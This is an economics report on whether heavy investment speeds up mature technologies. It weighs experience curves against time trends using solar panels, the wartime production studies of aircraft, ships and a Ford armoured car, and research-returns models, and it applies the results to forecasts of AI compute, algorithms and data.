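# Does Heavy Investment Speed Up Mature Technologies? Evidence from Solar Panels, Batteries, Chips and Electric Motors, and What It Implies for AI

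## The question and the terms it needs

Most technologies improve quickly while they are new and slowly once they are old. Economists, engineers and forecasters have studied this pattern since at least the 1930s. A recurring practical question in their work is whether a technology that has already slowed down will speed up again if people put far more money into it. The money might restore the old pace, only keep the field from slowing further, or only raise prices for the same scarce materials and experts.

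Solar panels are the best-known evidence that heavy investment can speed up a mature technology. Manufacturers were already making them in the 1950s. About half a century later, in 2004, Germany enormously increased its subsidies for solar power and set off a surge in demand, according to The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008). The industry had shipped a total of 3.1 gigawatts of panels by the end of 2003 and 3,178 gigawatts by the end of 2025, according to ITRPV (2026), a roadmap that solar manufacturers and researchers publish every year. Panels sold for about $0.80 per watt of capacity at the end of 2012, according to Reichelstein and Sahoo's *Cost- and Price Dynamics of Solar PV Modules* (2015), and for about $0.09 at the end of 2025, according to ITRPV. After inflation, the price fell by more than 90% between those two dates.

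Would any field that received enough money do the same? The answer matters especially to people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI), because investment in AI has risen very fast and they have to guess what will happen to progress if it keeps rising or levels off.

### Doublings and the experience curve

Cumulative production is the total amount an industry has ever made. In 2010 the world installed 17 gigawatts of solar panels, as much as in the previous four decades combined, so the cumulative total doubled in one year. In 2025 manufacturers shipped 706 gigawatts, about forty times as much, but at that rate the total will take about four and a half years to double again. In this report, a field is mature when its past effort is so large compared with this year's that the next doubling of the total is many years away.

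The focus on doublings comes from a 1936 paper by Theodore Paul Wright, the director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright plotted the cost of an airplane, and parts of that cost such as labour, against the airplane's place in the production sequence (first, second, fortieth and so on). The points lay close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, where each equal step along an axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Such a line means that every doubling of the total number built cuts the cost by the same percentage, which Wright put at about 20% for labour.

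The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, gives a small example in GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*. If the first 10 units cost $100 each on average, the first 20 cost $90 each on average and the first 40 cost $81. This regularity is the experience curve, or Wright's law, and the percentage fall per doubling is the learning rate, which is 10% in the example. (Accounts differ on what exactly Wright measured. GAO attributes to him a claim about the average cost of all units so far, and so does *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, while Mishina describes him as estimating the cost of the Nth airplane.)

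Wright's own evidence was modest, with one data series covering fewer than 150 airplanes and another fewer than 40. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe his conjecture as concerning a given model of airplane in a given plant, a much narrower case than a worldwide industry that changes its product every few years. Wright also did not call the result a learning curve. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that only one of Wright's three explanations clearly involves an organisation learning. The others would also fit economies of scale, meaning that a big factory makes things more cheaply than a small one however long either has been running.

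The Boston Consulting Group made a broader claim thirty years later. Bruce Henderson, the firm's founder, explains in *The Experience Curve* that the firm coined the name in 1966 to distinguish its idea from the older learning curve, which covered only direct labour. Henderson's version covered all costs, and he believed it held in any business and any industry, though he conceded that nobody had adequately explained the mechanism. By contrast, Our World in Data's *Learning curves* says that most technologies, including bicycles, fridges and coal power plants, do not follow Wright's law, while computers, solar panels and batteries do. If that is right, the solar boom may show how investment affects an unusually responsive technology but little about how it affects others. This is hard to check by casual observation because, as Clancy notes in *How useful are learning curves, really?*, technologies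 that never got cheap tend to be forgotten.

Estimates of the learning rate differ even for a single technology. For solar panels, Our World in Data uses 20%, an average over several published studies, while ITRPV calculates 26% from its own price series. The difference compounds each time the industry's total output doubles, which happened ten times between 2003 and 2025. Ten falls of 20% would leave about 11% of the starting price, and ten falls of 26% would leave about 5%.

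### The time trend

The rival description is a time trend, a constant percentage improvement per year regardless of how much anyone makes or spends. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and forecasters have since applied the same form to costs in many other fields. If a component gets 20% cheaper every two years and the time trend is the true description, the price falls at that rate whether factories make a thousand units or a million. A government that pays for extra units then gets more components but no faster progress. If the experience curve is true, buying the extra units brings the next price cut forward.

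Past data mostly do not show which of the two laws is right. Clancy imagines a solar industry in which costs fall 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to production, and customers double their purchases after each price cut. Total output then also doubles every two years, so plotting cost against cumulative production gives a perfect experience curve with a 20% learning rate, even though making panels did nothing to lower costs. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) also remarks that the two laws are not necessarily incompatible. Telling them apart requires a case in which production changed sharply in a short time.

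### Easy gains and the S-shaped path

Easy gains are improvements that take little effort while a technology is young. Solar panels had theirs while very few were installed. The chart *Solar pv prices vs cumulative capacity* gives a price of $106 a watt in 1976, already 94% below the 1956 price. By then the world had installed 0.3 megawatts, about as much as manufacturers shipped every thirteen seconds in 2025.

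Clancy describes a model by Auerswald, Kauffman, Lobo and Shell that offers one possible explanation for why early improvements come so easily. Suppose a production process has 100 steps, each starting at a random level of quality. The firm changes steps at random and keeps only the changes that help. At first about half of all changes help, because a random replacement for an average step is as likely to be better as worse. Once the firm has improved most of the steps, a random replacement is nearly always worse. In real factories, steps also depend on one another, so fixing one of the few bad steps tends to make several good ones worse.

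An experience curve already contains a slowdown of this kind. A workshop that makes 100 chairs a year doubles its total during the second year. The next doubling takes two years, the one after that four, and the one after that eight. If the learning rate stays at 20%, the workshop gains as much from each doubling as before, but its progress per year keeps slowing. Henderson observed the same pattern in labour costs: unless the job changed, each further cut of the same size took about twice as long as the last. Yearly progress alone therefore can't distinguish a field that has run out of ideas from one that still improves with each doubling but produces too little to double its total quickly.

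A different kind of slowdown occurs within a single design. Its performance often follows an S-shaped curve, with slow gains while engineers work out the basics, then fast gains, then a levelling off as the design nears some limit. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, lists S-shaped curves with exponential trends and experience curves as the standard growth curves. One example is PERC, a type of silicon solar cell. According to the ITRPV roadmap, the best PERC panels turn 21.7% of sunlight into electricity, and that figure has stopped rising. A newer cell type, TOPCon, overtook PERC in market share by 2024 and reaches 23.5%. The roadmap estimates that cells with a second light-absorbing layer stacked on the silicon should reach about 27.4% in 2028.

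A field can therefore keep improving after each of its designs levels off, as long as someone finds the next one. This complicates the argument that more money speeds up progress. More production plausibly helps a firm refine its existing design, but Clancy doubts that it does much to produce a completely different one. Research spending might or might not be more effective for that.

### Price and cost

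Cost is what a maker spends to produce a unit, and price is what a buyer pays for it. Researchers usually want cost but have to use price instead. Pillai (2015) notes that studies of solar panels use price in place of cost because cost data are usually unavailable.

A product's price can greatly understate how much a factory has learned. Mishina studied the Boeing factory in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber during the Second World War. Direct labour per airframe fell by 89%, from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. The price the government paid fell by only 40%, from $242,200 for the earliest bomber of the mass-produced version to $144,824 for the final one. Materials made up most of the cost of an airplane, and the later bombers were also much better.

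In a boom, price can mislead in the other direction by falling below cost. Reichelstein and Sahoo used the financial accounts of ten solar manufacturers to estimate the price that would have covered all their costs, including the cost of building the factories. Their estimate for the end of 2012 was $1.19 a watt, while buyers were paying about $0.80. Manufacturers had built too much capacity and were selling at a loss. But costs had also fallen faster than the industry's long-run learning rate of 20% implied, so the surge in investment had produced progress as well as excess capacity. A later price war in China made production unprofitable for many of the leading makers, according to PV Tech, and ITRPV records a small rise in price during 2025 after the Chinese authorities stepped in. Panels at $0.09 a watt are therefore cheap partly because the makers' shareholders are absorbing losses,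 which they could stop doing.

### What AI progress draws on

Forecasts of AI rely mainly on three inputs. Computing power is the amount of arithmetic that chips perform to train and run a model, and it grows when developers spend more or when each dollar buys faster chips. Algorithmic efficiency is how little of that arithmetic a model needs to reach a given ability. If a new training method reaches the same test score with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. Training data are the text, images and other examples from which a model learns. A company with more money can order more chips, as long as factories can make them and the grid can power them. It can hire more researchers, though they may not find good ideas any faster. It can pay people to write new examples, but it can't increase the amount that earlier generations wrote. Forecasters disagree about whether more money will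 keep all three inputs growing, and the record so far doesn't resolve the disagreement because investment and progress have risen together. LessWrong's *Technological forecasting* describes a further difficulty, that exponential growth looks just like the early part of an S-curve that later flattens at a ceiling.

### Two intuitions

Many people at first expect heavy investment to do little for a mature technology. Engineers make the cheap and obvious improvements first, so those that remain are hard or close to a physical limit. Ten times as many people would then work on the same few remaining ideas, and much of the budget would go on outbidding one another. The early years of the solar boom fit this view fairly well. The supply of pure silicon did not keep pace with German demand, and the price of silicon rose from $25 a kilogram in 2003 to as much as $250 in 2008. The Economist reported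 that the long fall in panel prices abruptly stopped.

Others think progress follows effort, so more money makes it faster. On this view, an old field is slow mainly because each year's effort is tiny compared with all the effort before it, as with the chairs, and multiplying the effort makes doublings frequent again. Henderson stated the idea in *The Experience Curve Reviewed* (1974), writing that costs decline quickly if growth is fast and slowly if growth is slow. The B-17 illustrates this, though it was a young product in an industry that already knew how to build airplanes. Monthly deliveries from Boeing's Seattle plant rose from 5 to 362 in two and a half years, and labour per airframe fell by almost nine-tenths over roughly the same period. Sustaining this pace requires production to keep growing, since each doubling of cumulative output takes as much new production as all that came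 before.

Someone who holds the first view can accept all of that and still argue that bombers in 1941 had plenty of easy gains left, as did silicon panels despite their age. Someone who holds the second view can answer that people call gains easy only after somebody has invested in achieving them.

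## What it would mean for money to revive a mature field

People who say that money can speed up a mature technology may mean one of three things. They may mean that the technology improves more each year than it did before the investment, or that each doubling of accumulated effort still improves it as much as when easy gains remained. They may also mean that money gets the field off a plateau by paying for a new design, as when solar manufacturers moved to TOPCon cells because PERC cells were levelling off.

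Faster progress per year is the easiest of these to achieve, because a field can do it even if its gain per doubling shrinks and nobody invents a new design.

### Progress per year and progress per doubling

In symbols, Wright's law is

cost = a × Q^(−b)

where Q is cumulative output, a is the cost of the very first unit and b measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32. If b were 1, every doubling would halve the cost.

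When Q grows by a few percent in a year, cost falls by roughly b times that percentage. Yearly progress therefore depends on the gain per doubling and on how fast the accumulated total grows. A subsidy can speed up that growth as soon as manufacturers expand production, but it does not necessarily change b.

Suppose an industry has made 100 units so far, makes 5 a year and has a learning rate of 20%. Its cumulative output grows by 5% this year and its cost falls by about 1.6%. If a government pays the industry to triple its output to 15 units a year, cumulative output grows by 15% and cost falls by about 4.4% in the first year. If output stays at 15, cumulative output reaches 250 after ten years. The next 15 units add only 6% to it, and cost falls by about 1.9% that year. About three years later, cost is falling no faster than it was before the subsidy, though the industry still makes three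 times as much each year.

What happens after the first year depends on whether output keeps growing:

| Path of output | Fall in cost, year 1 | Year 11 | Year 21 | Units made in year 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 5 |
| Triples to 15 and stays there | 4.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 15 |
| Triples to 15, then grows 5% a year | 4.4% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 40 |
| Triples to 15, then grows 15% a year | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 245 |

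Sustaining the pace of progress depends more on how fast effort grows than on how large it is. To keep up the first year's pace, the industry has to raise output by 15% every year. By year 21 it makes almost fifty times as much as before the subsidy, and few products have enough demand for that.

If output triples and then grows by 5% a year, the yearly fall in cost drifts back towards 1.6%. Cumulative output still ends up about three times as large as it would have been if output had grown by 5% a year from 5 units, so cost ends up about 30% lower. A one-time jump in spending therefore lowers cost permanently but speeds up its fall only temporarily. Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, derives a similar result for a policy that suddenly redirects innovation towards saving energy. The policy opens up new opportunities at first, but its effect on the pace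 fades exponentially if output keeps growing.

Suppose the easy gains have gone and the industry's learning rate has dropped from 20% to 10%. Tripling annual output from 5 to 15 would still raise the first year's fall in cost from 1.6% to about 2.1%. Costs would be falling faster than before, even though each doubling of cumulative output cut them by half as much and nobody had found a new design.

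The gain per doubling can also shrink because part of the cost does not respond to experience. Pueyo models this with a floor, cost = floor + a × Q^(−b), so that experience reduces only the part above the floor. Onshore wind power seems to be approaching such a floor. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, found that turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen on average in almost three decades. They suggest that bigger turbines are cheaper per unit of capacity but harder to install. They forecast that wind electricity will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050, with a floor of about $35. At that point, halving the part above the floor would reduce the total by only 9%.

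New designs tend to appear in the data as jumps. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) charts how much less computation the chess program Stockfish needed over time to play equally well. Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish improved in small steps, apart from one large jump in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. An industry-wide experience curve usually smooths out such jumps because it combines every design that does the same job. A steady learning rate may therefore depend on a continuing supply of new designs.

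### Why steady growth hides the cause

Clancy's imagined solar industry, where costs fell on a schedule of their own, is an instance of a result that Sahal derived in 1979. Suppose cumulative output grows at a steady rate g and cost falls at a steady rate m, so that

Q = Q₀ × e^(gt) and cost = B × e^(−mt)

where t is the number of years and Q₀ and B are the starting values. Solving the equation for output gives t = ln(Q/Q₀)/g. Putting that into the equation for cost gives

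cost = constant × Q^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with b equal to m/g, whatever made the cost fall.

Real data fit this closely. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated all three quantities separately for 51 products. For solar panels, m was 0.121 and g was 0.318, so prices fell by about 11% a year while cumulative output grew by about 37%. The ratio of m to g is 0.38, which matches the b they got by fitting Wright's law directly and corresponds to a learning rate of 23%.

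Their figures for milk show how the fitted b can mislead. Milk production improved by about 2% a year over 78 years while cumulative output grew by only 0.7% a year, so the fitted b was 2.6. Dairy farming much more plausibly improved for reasons that had little to do with cumulative output, since a b of 2.6 would mean that each doubling of all the milk ever produced cuts the cost by 83%.

Ups and downs in production help less than one would expect in separating the two laws, because a running total of output smooths them out. For magnesium, the yearly growth rate of output varied three times as much as that of the running total.

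The two laws give different forecasts when growth changes. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all useful energy by about 2036 if they kept expanding at current rates, so their growth has to slow before then. Under a time trend, solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Under Wright's law and plausible scenarios for slower growth, it would cost $12 to $15. A surge of investment would raise growth instead, so Wright's law would forecast lower costs than the time trend.

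### When the effort is research

Factory output is a poor measure of effort in a field like algorithm design, where progress comes from research. Economists use a related equation there, which Erdil and colleagues call the Jones law of motion after a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

growth of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of the technology, for instance how many units a dollar buys or how little computation a program needs. I is research effort per year, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. If β is above zero, improvements get harder to find as the technology advances. If λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.

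For A to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant. Each 1% rise in A lowers it by about β percent and each 1% rise in I raises it by about λ percent, so the two effects cancel only when

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of I

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, written r. If r is 1 and research effort grows by 10% a year, the technology eventually improves by 10% a year. If r is 0.5, it improves by 5% a year.

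Wright's law is a special case of this equation. If A is the number of units a dollar buys and I is yearly output, then λ is 1, β is 1/b and r is b. An industry with a 20% learning rate has an r of about 0.32.

In the research version too, a one-time jump in spending speeds up progress only temporarily. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32 for software, which gives an r of 1.25. With those values, doubling research effort overnight would speed up progress by about 32%. But every doubling of A slows progress by about 20%, so the extra speed would wear off. If effort then resumed its earlier growth, A would eventually return to its old growth rate, at about 2.4 times the level it would have reached without the jump.

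A jump in spending would raise the growth rate permanently only if β were zero, as it is in an influential 1990 model by the economist Paul Romer. If research effort stays constant, growth fades when β is positive, stays the same when β is zero and accelerates when β is negative, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They cite evidence that β is well above zero in industries from farming to semiconductors, which is why steady progress there has needed ever more research.

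These numbers are hard to estimate. Erdil and colleagues argue that any measure of research effort should at least fit the data better than assuming effort makes no difference (λ = 0), and they report that often no available measure does. The measures may fail because researchers counted the wrong people or missed ideas from neighbouring fields, so this result does not show that research is useless. It does mean that many published values of r rest on the assumption that effort drives progress.

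### How well the curves have forecast

Experience curves have a fairly good record as forecasting tools. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. For each past year, they fitted every formula to the data up to that year and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, and the time trend came close behind. A formula based only on the current year's output, which would capture economies of scale, was slightly worse at short range. They dropped a formula that combined time with cumulative output because it fitted past data well but made large, erratic forecasting errors.

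In the error model that Nagy and colleagues fitted, the typical forecast error grew steadily, from about 10% one year ahead to a factor of about 1.5 ten years ahead and almost 3 twenty years ahead.

Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test on their 51 products, fitting each forecast to only six years of data. For Wright's law they also supplied the actual later output, which a real forecaster would not know. Even with that advantage it only slightly outperformed the time trend. They also worked out how large the errors should be. If cumulative output grows steadily, the expected squared error, on a logarithmic scale, is

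σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here σ² is the size of the random year-to-year shocks, τ is the number of years ahead and m is now the number of yearly changes used to fit the curve. The τ term comes from future shocks, which add up over time. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the slope, which matters more the further ahead one looks. For solar panels, after a correction for shocks that carry over into the next year, the 95% range extends roughly a factor of 3 in either direction at ten years and a factor of 6 at twenty.

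Under their more general formula, experience curves are least reliable when growth is about to change sharply, as it might with a surge of investment. If cumulative output has grown smoothly and is about to grow three times as fast, the part of the squared error that comes from misjudging the slope becomes nine times as large. With twenty years of data and a ten-year horizon, this nearly doubles the typical error on the logarithmic scale.

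A forecaster also has to decide whose experience to count when projecting costs. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that equally defensible choices can lead to materially different projections even when the learning rate is the same.

Still, the alternatives have often done worse. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections of solar costs from the models that inform climate policy. On average, the projections had costs falling by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none had them falling by as much as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. In 2021, Meng and colleagues compared expert judgement with curve-based forecasts for six energy technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the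 curves did better, although *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* adds that every method underestimated how fast costs would fall. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, note that for several decades forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

This record applies mainly to technologies that improve. Lafond and colleagues started from technologies chosen because they had become significantly cheaper or better, and Way and colleagues think the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. The price of coal, for instance, shows no long-run trend despite more than a century of growing production and better mining methods, because miners have had to dig less accessible deposits.

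### The argument in four premises

The argument that money can restore the pace of a mature field, and that AI developers can expect the same, needs four premises:

1. Progress follows accumulated effort and not only the calendar.
2. The gain per doubling of effort survives after the easy gains have gone.
3. Extra money turns into extra effective effort.
4. The inputs to AI behave like solar panels, batteries, chips and motors in these respects.

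The forecasting record can't settle the first premise because output grew too steadily in most of the data. The next section therefore examines cases where something other than falling cost abruptly changed production, especially the Second World War.

The sections on solar panels, lithium-ion batteries, computer chips and electric motors test whether the gain per doubling persists. A somewhat smaller gain would not defeat the argument, as the example with a 10% learning rate shows. But if the gain keeps shrinking, a field needs ever larger increases in spending to maintain the same yearly progress, and once it reaches its floor, more spending produces no further progress.

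Erdil and colleagues also point out that doubling a research budget may not double the research effort. If the extra demand raises salaries by a third, twice the money hires only one and a half times as many people, and the newcomers may be less productive than existing researchers. Materials can also become more expensive, as silicon did early in the solar boom. The section on why heavy spending sometimes buys little progress covers this problem, and the solar section is also relevant.

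The comparison with AI could fail even if the other premises hold for physical products. Computing power is the input most like the historical cases, because chip makers accumulate production experience. Algorithms improve through research, so the relevant number is r instead of a learning rate. The part of the training data that earlier generations wrote may have no experience curve at all. AI systems can also do some of the research that improves their successors, which solar panels and electric motors cannot do. The sections on computing power, algorithmic efficiency and training data cover these inputs separately.

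## Is it the spending or the passing of time?

If progress depends only on the passing of time, costs will fall at the same pace whatever anyone spends, and the first premise of the argument for spending is false. A well-fitting experience curve does not rule this out, for three reasons.

Cheaper goods sell more, so falling costs can cause extra production instead of resulting from it, as in Clancy's imagined solar industry. Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to making the product. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, mention knowledge that spills over from other industries and improvements in a country's economic institutions. Researchers can try to account for outside causes by fitting costs to both time and accumulated output. But in most industries accumulated output grows so steadily that it moves almost in step with time, as in Sahal's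 result. Almost any split of the effect between the two then fits the data about equally well.

Lafond and colleagues list several studies that had trouble separating the effect of experience from that of time. When Papineau added a time trend to data on renewable energy in several countries, the estimated effect of experience shrank greatly. Levitt, List and Syverson studied defects in a car plant. In their weekly data, one of the two factors appeared to reduce defects and the other to increase them. The contradiction disappeared when they used daily data, which had many more observations.

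### How wrong a cost curve can be

The economist William Nordhaus analysed the error in 2014 with a simple model, in which cost falls both with experience and with time:

cost = B × Q^(−b) × e^(−at)

As before, Q is cumulative output and b measures the effect of experience. The last term makes cost fall at a steady rate a every year, whatever anyone produces. Price equals cost, buyers respond to it, and demand also grows for reasons of its own, such as rising incomes:

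yearly sales = D × cost^(−ε) × e^(dt)

D is a constant, ε is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and d is the yearly growth of demand at a constant price. If everything grows steadily, a researcher who fits Wright's law to the resulting data gets

fitted b = (a + b × d) / (d + ε × a)

Suppose the true b is 0.15, a learning rate of about 10%, while a is 4% a year, d is 6% a year and ε is 1. The fitted b is then 0.49, a learning rate of about 29%. A government that relied on the fitted curve would expect each extra doubling of output to cut costs by about 29%, when the actual cut would be about 10%.

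The fitted b equals the true b when a is zero, however strongly buyers respond to price. But when a is above zero, the fitted b can be badly wrong even if buyers ignore price. Setting ε to zero in the example raises the fitted b to 0.82. A good test therefore needs an industry whose customers don't care about cost and whose output grows unevenly, so that the effect of experience can be separated from the effect of time.

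In 2012, Thompson made a similar criticism using a simulation. He assumed that costs depended only on time and on random shocks that persisted from one period to the next, and that sales rose when prices fell. Experience curves fitted to the simulated data still showed an effect of experience. A shock that lowers costs for years also raises sales during those years, so the extra output appears to have lowered the costs.

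### Orders that followed the battlefield

American military production in the Second World War came close to what the critics ask for, because orders depended on the fighting more than on cost. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. A War Department review board wrote in August 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". In 1940 the government had twelve criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 it had three: fast delivery, saving the best factories for the hardest work, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery.

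Price could still have a small effect on orders, since the army could favour the cheaper of two similar airplanes or reward an efficient firm with repeat orders. But most manufacturers were already working near full capacity, which left the government little room to choose.

Output also rose, levelled off and fell within a few years, so cumulative output was less closely correlated with time than it is in peacetime. Lafond and colleagues used this to estimate the effects of cumulative output and time separately. They assembled 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, mostly for aircraft, with some for ships and 23 from Ford's archives. They had early and late unit costs for 523 military products, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. They also used monthly indices of the prices in War Department contracts.

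Ford's M-20 armoured car, one of the products in the data, went into production in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month that September, dropped steeply by the following spring and never recovered to its peak, yet labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously. If costs had depended on the rate of output, as economies of scale imply, they should have risen when output fell. But one product can't show whether experience or time was responsible, because both only increase.

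Lafond and colleagues therefore pooled the products and compared changes in cost with changes in accumulated output. If costs fall just as fast in months when accumulated output barely grows, the passing of time explains the decline. The raw learning rate in the table comes from fitting costs to accumulated output alone. The controlled learning rate is the effect of experience after adjusting for a time trend common to all the products, the only other cause included here.

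| Data | Raw learning rate | Controlled learning rate | Share of the cost fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Taken together, experience and time contributed roughly equally. The current month's output added almost nothing once the fit included both.

The split between experience and time is approximate. When Lafond and colleagues let each War Department branch have its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original value. The labour result held under the same test. The estimates also depend on how much each industry had made before the war, which nobody recorded properly. Under a wide range of plausible assumptions, the time trend's share stays below about 70%.

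The progress credited to time may itself have depended on the spending. In the labour data, the time trend alone cut hours by about 23% a year, roughly twice the yearly fall in the long-run price of solar panels. Waiting is unlikely to have achieved that. The trend probably includes the effects of new machinery and federal research, both funded by wartime spending. Bahk and Gort's 1993 study of individual plants found that the effect of calendar time vanished or even reversed after allowing for how modern a plant's equipment was. However, Lafond and colleagues tested whether total war production lowered the cost of individual products and found no consistent effect.

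Individual products varied widely around these averages, partly because many of the data series are short and noisy. In shipbuilding, a 1945 study by Searle found that how fast costs fell differed more between yards than between types of ship in the same yard, so management may have mattered. Lafond and colleagues conclude that a government should expect results only from products whose costs have fallen with experience.

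### Aircraft plants under pressure

Battlefield needs determined how many bombers the United States wanted, but officials chose which factories would build them. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) found that the aircraft plants that had produced the most by May 1945 were already more productive than the others sixteen months earlier. Part of the classic wartime learning curve therefore probably reflects good plants getting more orders.

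Ilzetzki dealt with this by using an instrument, a quantity that shifts the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through it. For each aircraft model at each plant, the instrument was that month's output of the same broad type of aircraft, such as bombers, fighters or trainers, at all the other plants. Demand for fighters surged in 1943, for example, as commanders concluded that bombers needed escorts. That view strengthened in August, when 60 of 376 bombers were lost in a raid on Schweinfurt, which was beyond the fighters' range. Fighter plants then got more orders for a reason unrelated to how well any one of them was run.

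Ilzetzki also compared plants within the same month, so improvements that reached all plants over time don't affect the estimate. Each extra 1% of demand raised productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital combined, by about a third of a percent within a year. Floor space in use served as a proxy for capital. If the estimate holds for large changes, doubling a plant's orders would raise its productivity by about a quarter. Controlling for investment in equipment hardly changed the result.

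In plants that were already using their buildings and machines intensively early in the war, labour productivity rose 60% more than in other plants, and combined productivity rose twice as much. Ilzetzki's explanation is that a plant with spare capacity can meet new orders by running longer, while a plant near its limit has to find a better way of working.

Before 1940, workers built most airplanes largely by hand, one at a time. Ilzetzki's team searched newspapers and company reports for the first mention of each new mass-production technique and found that nearly half of the plants had adopted at least one by the end of the war. Plants that had made more aircraft were more likely to adopt new techniques a year later, but only if they had started the war near capacity. Plants also sent work out to smaller feeder factories, whose share of the labour in a typical airplane rose from 10% to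 30%. The typical plant lost between 5% and 9% of its working hours to absenteeism during 1943. To reduce it, managers sent nurses to visit absent workers and paid for childcare, and one company ran a monthly sweepstake with $10,000 in war bonds for people who never missed a day. Ilzetzki could not establish how much each of these changes contributed, and some wartime managers thought outsourcing was more trouble than it was worth.

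These results point to spending rather than the passing of time, but they point less clearly to accumulated effort. Once Ilzetzki allowed for current production, the effect of accumulated output faded quickly. Lafond and colleagues found almost the reverse, with current production adding little once they allowed for accumulated output. Ilzetzki does not reject learning by doing, because current and accumulated output move together closely and the instrument works better for current orders than for past ones.

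The disagreement matters when a boom ends. If accumulated experience lowers costs, they should stay down after orders fall, but if the pressure of current orders lowers them, some of the gain may disappear. Ilzetzki could not tell how long the wartime gains lasted, because the estimates become very imprecise beyond about a year.

### What the extra production stood for

Boeing's B-17 plant lost some of its productivity gains when it cut production in response to falling orders. Labour per airframe rose by about 40% between August and December 1944. Neither accumulated output nor the passing of time can explain this rise, since both kept increasing and should have reduced labour. However, the plant was also converting to the newer B-29 at the time, which may account for some of the rise.

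Mishina fitted a standard learning curve to the B-17 data and got a learning rate of 28%, but the errors were not random, which suggests that the curve leaves something out. He then checked the usual explanations against the plant's records. Economies of scale are not the explanation, because 96% of the wartime investment was in place by the end of 1942. Boeing had planned the factory for 75 bombers a month, and it eventually reached almost five times that rate.

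Workers' practice on the shop floor is not a good explanation either. The number of workers peaked in February 1942, and the skilled craftsmen who had built the early bombers were joining the armed forces or becoming supervisors. Boeing replaced them largely with people who had never worked in a factory. It employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944, when output peaked. Mishina instead credits the production system, meaning the way work moved through the building. The time an airframe spent in the plant fell from about a month and a half in late 1942 to about half a month in 1944. The plant's tooling superintendent attributed much of the saving to more uniform parts, which needed less reworking during assembly.

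Mishina concluded that accumulated output did not cause the improvement. Lafond and colleagues reply that this does not hold for their much larger collection of products. Mishina studied a single plant that was reorganising as it grew, which may not be typical.

Evidence from shipyards suggests that machinery mattered more than experience. American yards delivered more than 2,400 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, between the end of 1941 and the end of 1944, and labour per ship fell sharply. In 1965 Rapping attributed the fall to learning from experience. In 2001 Thompson used better data on the yards' equipment and found that Rapping's approach had greatly overestimated learning, and that most of the improvement came from giving workers more capital to work with.

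On Thompson's account, money made shipyards more productive through ordinary investment in equipment. The fall in labour hours overstates the fall in total cost, because the yards had to pay for that equipment. Another doubling of output without more equipment would have saved much less labour. This may partly explain why Lafond and colleagues found much lower learning rates in unit costs than in labour hours. Investment can't fully explain the productivity gains in aircraft, because Ilzetzki still found gains after allowing for floor space and equipment, and labour hours at Boeing kept falling after most of its new capacity was in place.

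Process research, or research into making a product more cheaply, is another candidate. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) examined the learning curves of individual products at a large maker of specialty chemicals. Cost was most closely linked to accumulated output for products on which the firm had run specific process research projects. They argue that production raises the return on such research, since a saving of a dollar a ton is worth more on a product that sells in large volumes. Firms therefore do more research on the products they make most, and the resulting savings appear in the experience curve as an effect of production. If so, a production subsidy works mainly by making research more profitable, and the same money might achieve more if spent directly on research. Lafond and colleagues could not check this for the war because they found no monthly research data for individual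 products.

These studies weaken the idea that a factory learns simply by producing. They are weaker evidence against the idea that progress responds to effort, because machinery, reorganisation and process research all require someone to decide to spend money.

### New airplanes and old trucks

The war is a much weaker test of whether mature products respond to spending, because airplane makers still had plenty of easy gains left. Their industry was young, with the average firm dating from 1927 and the average plant from 1934. They could also borrow the assembly line, which car makers had used for decades, and some hired managers from the car industry to do so.

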